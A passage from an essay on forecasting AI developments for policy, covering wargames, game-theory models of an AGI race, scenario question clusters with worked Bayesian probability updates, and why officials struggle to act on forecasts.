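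Running the same exercise with several groups shows how much the result depends on who is playing. If ten groups given the same crisis recommend ten different responses, no single session is a good guide to a real government's behaviour. Agreement would be more encouraging, but could also mean that the players share the same assumptions. To test accuracy, organisers could have players act out real decisions shortly before they are due, such as a vote on an AI bill or a round of talks between two governments, then compare the results with what actually happens.

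RAND has also applied game theory to the race for AGI, in a report to help policymakers with the race's uncertainties and trade-offs. A model of a race can show which incentives would make cooperation more attractive. To build a track record like those from this field's tournaments, it would also have to predict specific decisions by specific dates.

Any such model has to assume a list of actors and options, and AI may change both. Suppose a new developer joins the three-way negotiation with a position of zero months, an influence of 60 and a stake of 100. The starting point falls from 5.5 months to 3.7, although every number for the original actors was correct. And if the larger developer decides to keep its model for internal use, the outcome can't be described as a number of months of testing before release. Role-players can at least invent a move that the organisers didn't think of, but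 they would struggle to represent an actor that doesn't exist yet, such as an AI system that negotiates for itself.

### From scenarios to short-range questions

Scenario planners avoid some of these difficulties by describing several futures without claiming to know which will happen. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the futurist Herman Kahn's idea that scenarios provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say whether this leads to better decisions. fp21 found little evidence that such methods work, partly because their users have shown little interest in testing them. It treats the lack of evidence as a reason for caution and more research, not as proof that the methods fail.

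In their 2020 essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. They argue that scenarios are often too broad to be useful, while individual forecasts are too narrow. Their remedy is the *question cluster*, a set of short-range questions whose answers indicate which scenario is coming about. Forecasters can give probabilities for these questions now and be scored on them within months or a few years.

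Take a scenario in which AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030, and suppose planners give it a 20% chance. One question in the cluster might be whether outside testers will confirm by the end of 2027 that an AI agent has completed a software project lasting several weeks. The planners think there is a 60% chance of seeing this sign if the scenario is coming and a 15% chance if it is not. If the sign appears, the probability of the scenario becomes

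(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

If the first sign has not appeared by the deadline, the probability falls to 10.5%. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, but only if it provided independent evidence. Two benchmark scores that rise for the same reason should count as little more than one.

The cluster can be informative before anything resolves. The planners' numbers imply a 24% chance of seeing the sign. If a group of good forecasters says 40%, the planners should ask why. Anyone who accepts both the 40% and the two conditional chances must also accept a 56% chance of the scenario.

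The weak point is the estimate of how likely the sign is with and without the scenario. Scores on the short-range question can show who predicts software agents well, but not whether the sign is four times as likely when the scenario is coming. If agents have a 40% chance of completing such a project even when the scenario is not coming, the sign raises the scenario's probability only from 20% to 27%. Conflict researchers could estimate a figure like this from past wars, but AI forecasters have to rely on argument, as they did when they chose cruxes for the dispute over catastrophe.

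Sarma and colleagues give planners similar advice with less emphasis on probabilities. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They want governments to prepare for AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as governments already do for a war over Taiwan. They also want planners to choose in advance which events would trigger a review of their plans. The evidence should suit the policy, so new capabilities would prompt safety measures, and actual job losses would prompt help for workers.

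Planners still need probabilities, because they have limited money and many plausible scenarios. Suppose an emergency programme would cost $300 million and save $1 billion if the research scenario came about. It would be worth paying for if the probability of that scenario were above 30%. The sign that raises the probability from 20% to 50% would therefore make a good trigger, but the weaker sign, which leaves it at 27%, wouldn't justify the spending. Waiting for a sign makes sense only if planners can still set up the programme in time. If it takes four years to train the staff, a sign that appears at the end of 2027 comes too late for a change due by 2030.

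### Whether officials act on forecasts

A trigger is useful only if somebody acts when it goes off, and even ordinary forecasts have been hard to put to use. Between 2010 and 2020, American intelligence agencies sponsored both a prediction market and an algorithm for combining people's forecasts, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that the agencies struggled to build these methods into their analysis. For *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) interviewed policy experts and former analysts about how to make forecasting platforms more useful, and considered the British government's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a possible model.

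Professional culture is part of the problem. Feder thought the CIA saw analysts as people who write reports, and regarded those who used models as mere "methodologists". At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said prominent experts have little to gain from giving numbers, because at best they tie with less prominent people and at worst they lose status. A phrase like "a distinct possibility" is safer, since it can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

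Experience may even make people less willing to take advice. fp21 describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore it and ended up less accurate than non-experts.

In a 2017 report, the Washington think tank CNAS studied a State Department bureau that used Good Judgment's tournaments for its work on narcotics and law enforcement. CNAS recommended that forecasters update their numbers continuously and build them into a framework for making decisions. Even when officials use forecasts, greater accuracy may not produce better policy. Whether it does is the question "we care most about", according to Thomas Scherer, who wrote fp21's review.

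Officials may also have a good reason to ignore a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change it. They recommend conditional questions. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year at 20% under present rules and 12% if outside testing becomes compulsory. A minister could then weigh a reduction of eight percentage points against the cost of the tests. At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that researchers start with the questions policymakers already care about, then ask how forecasting could help answer them.
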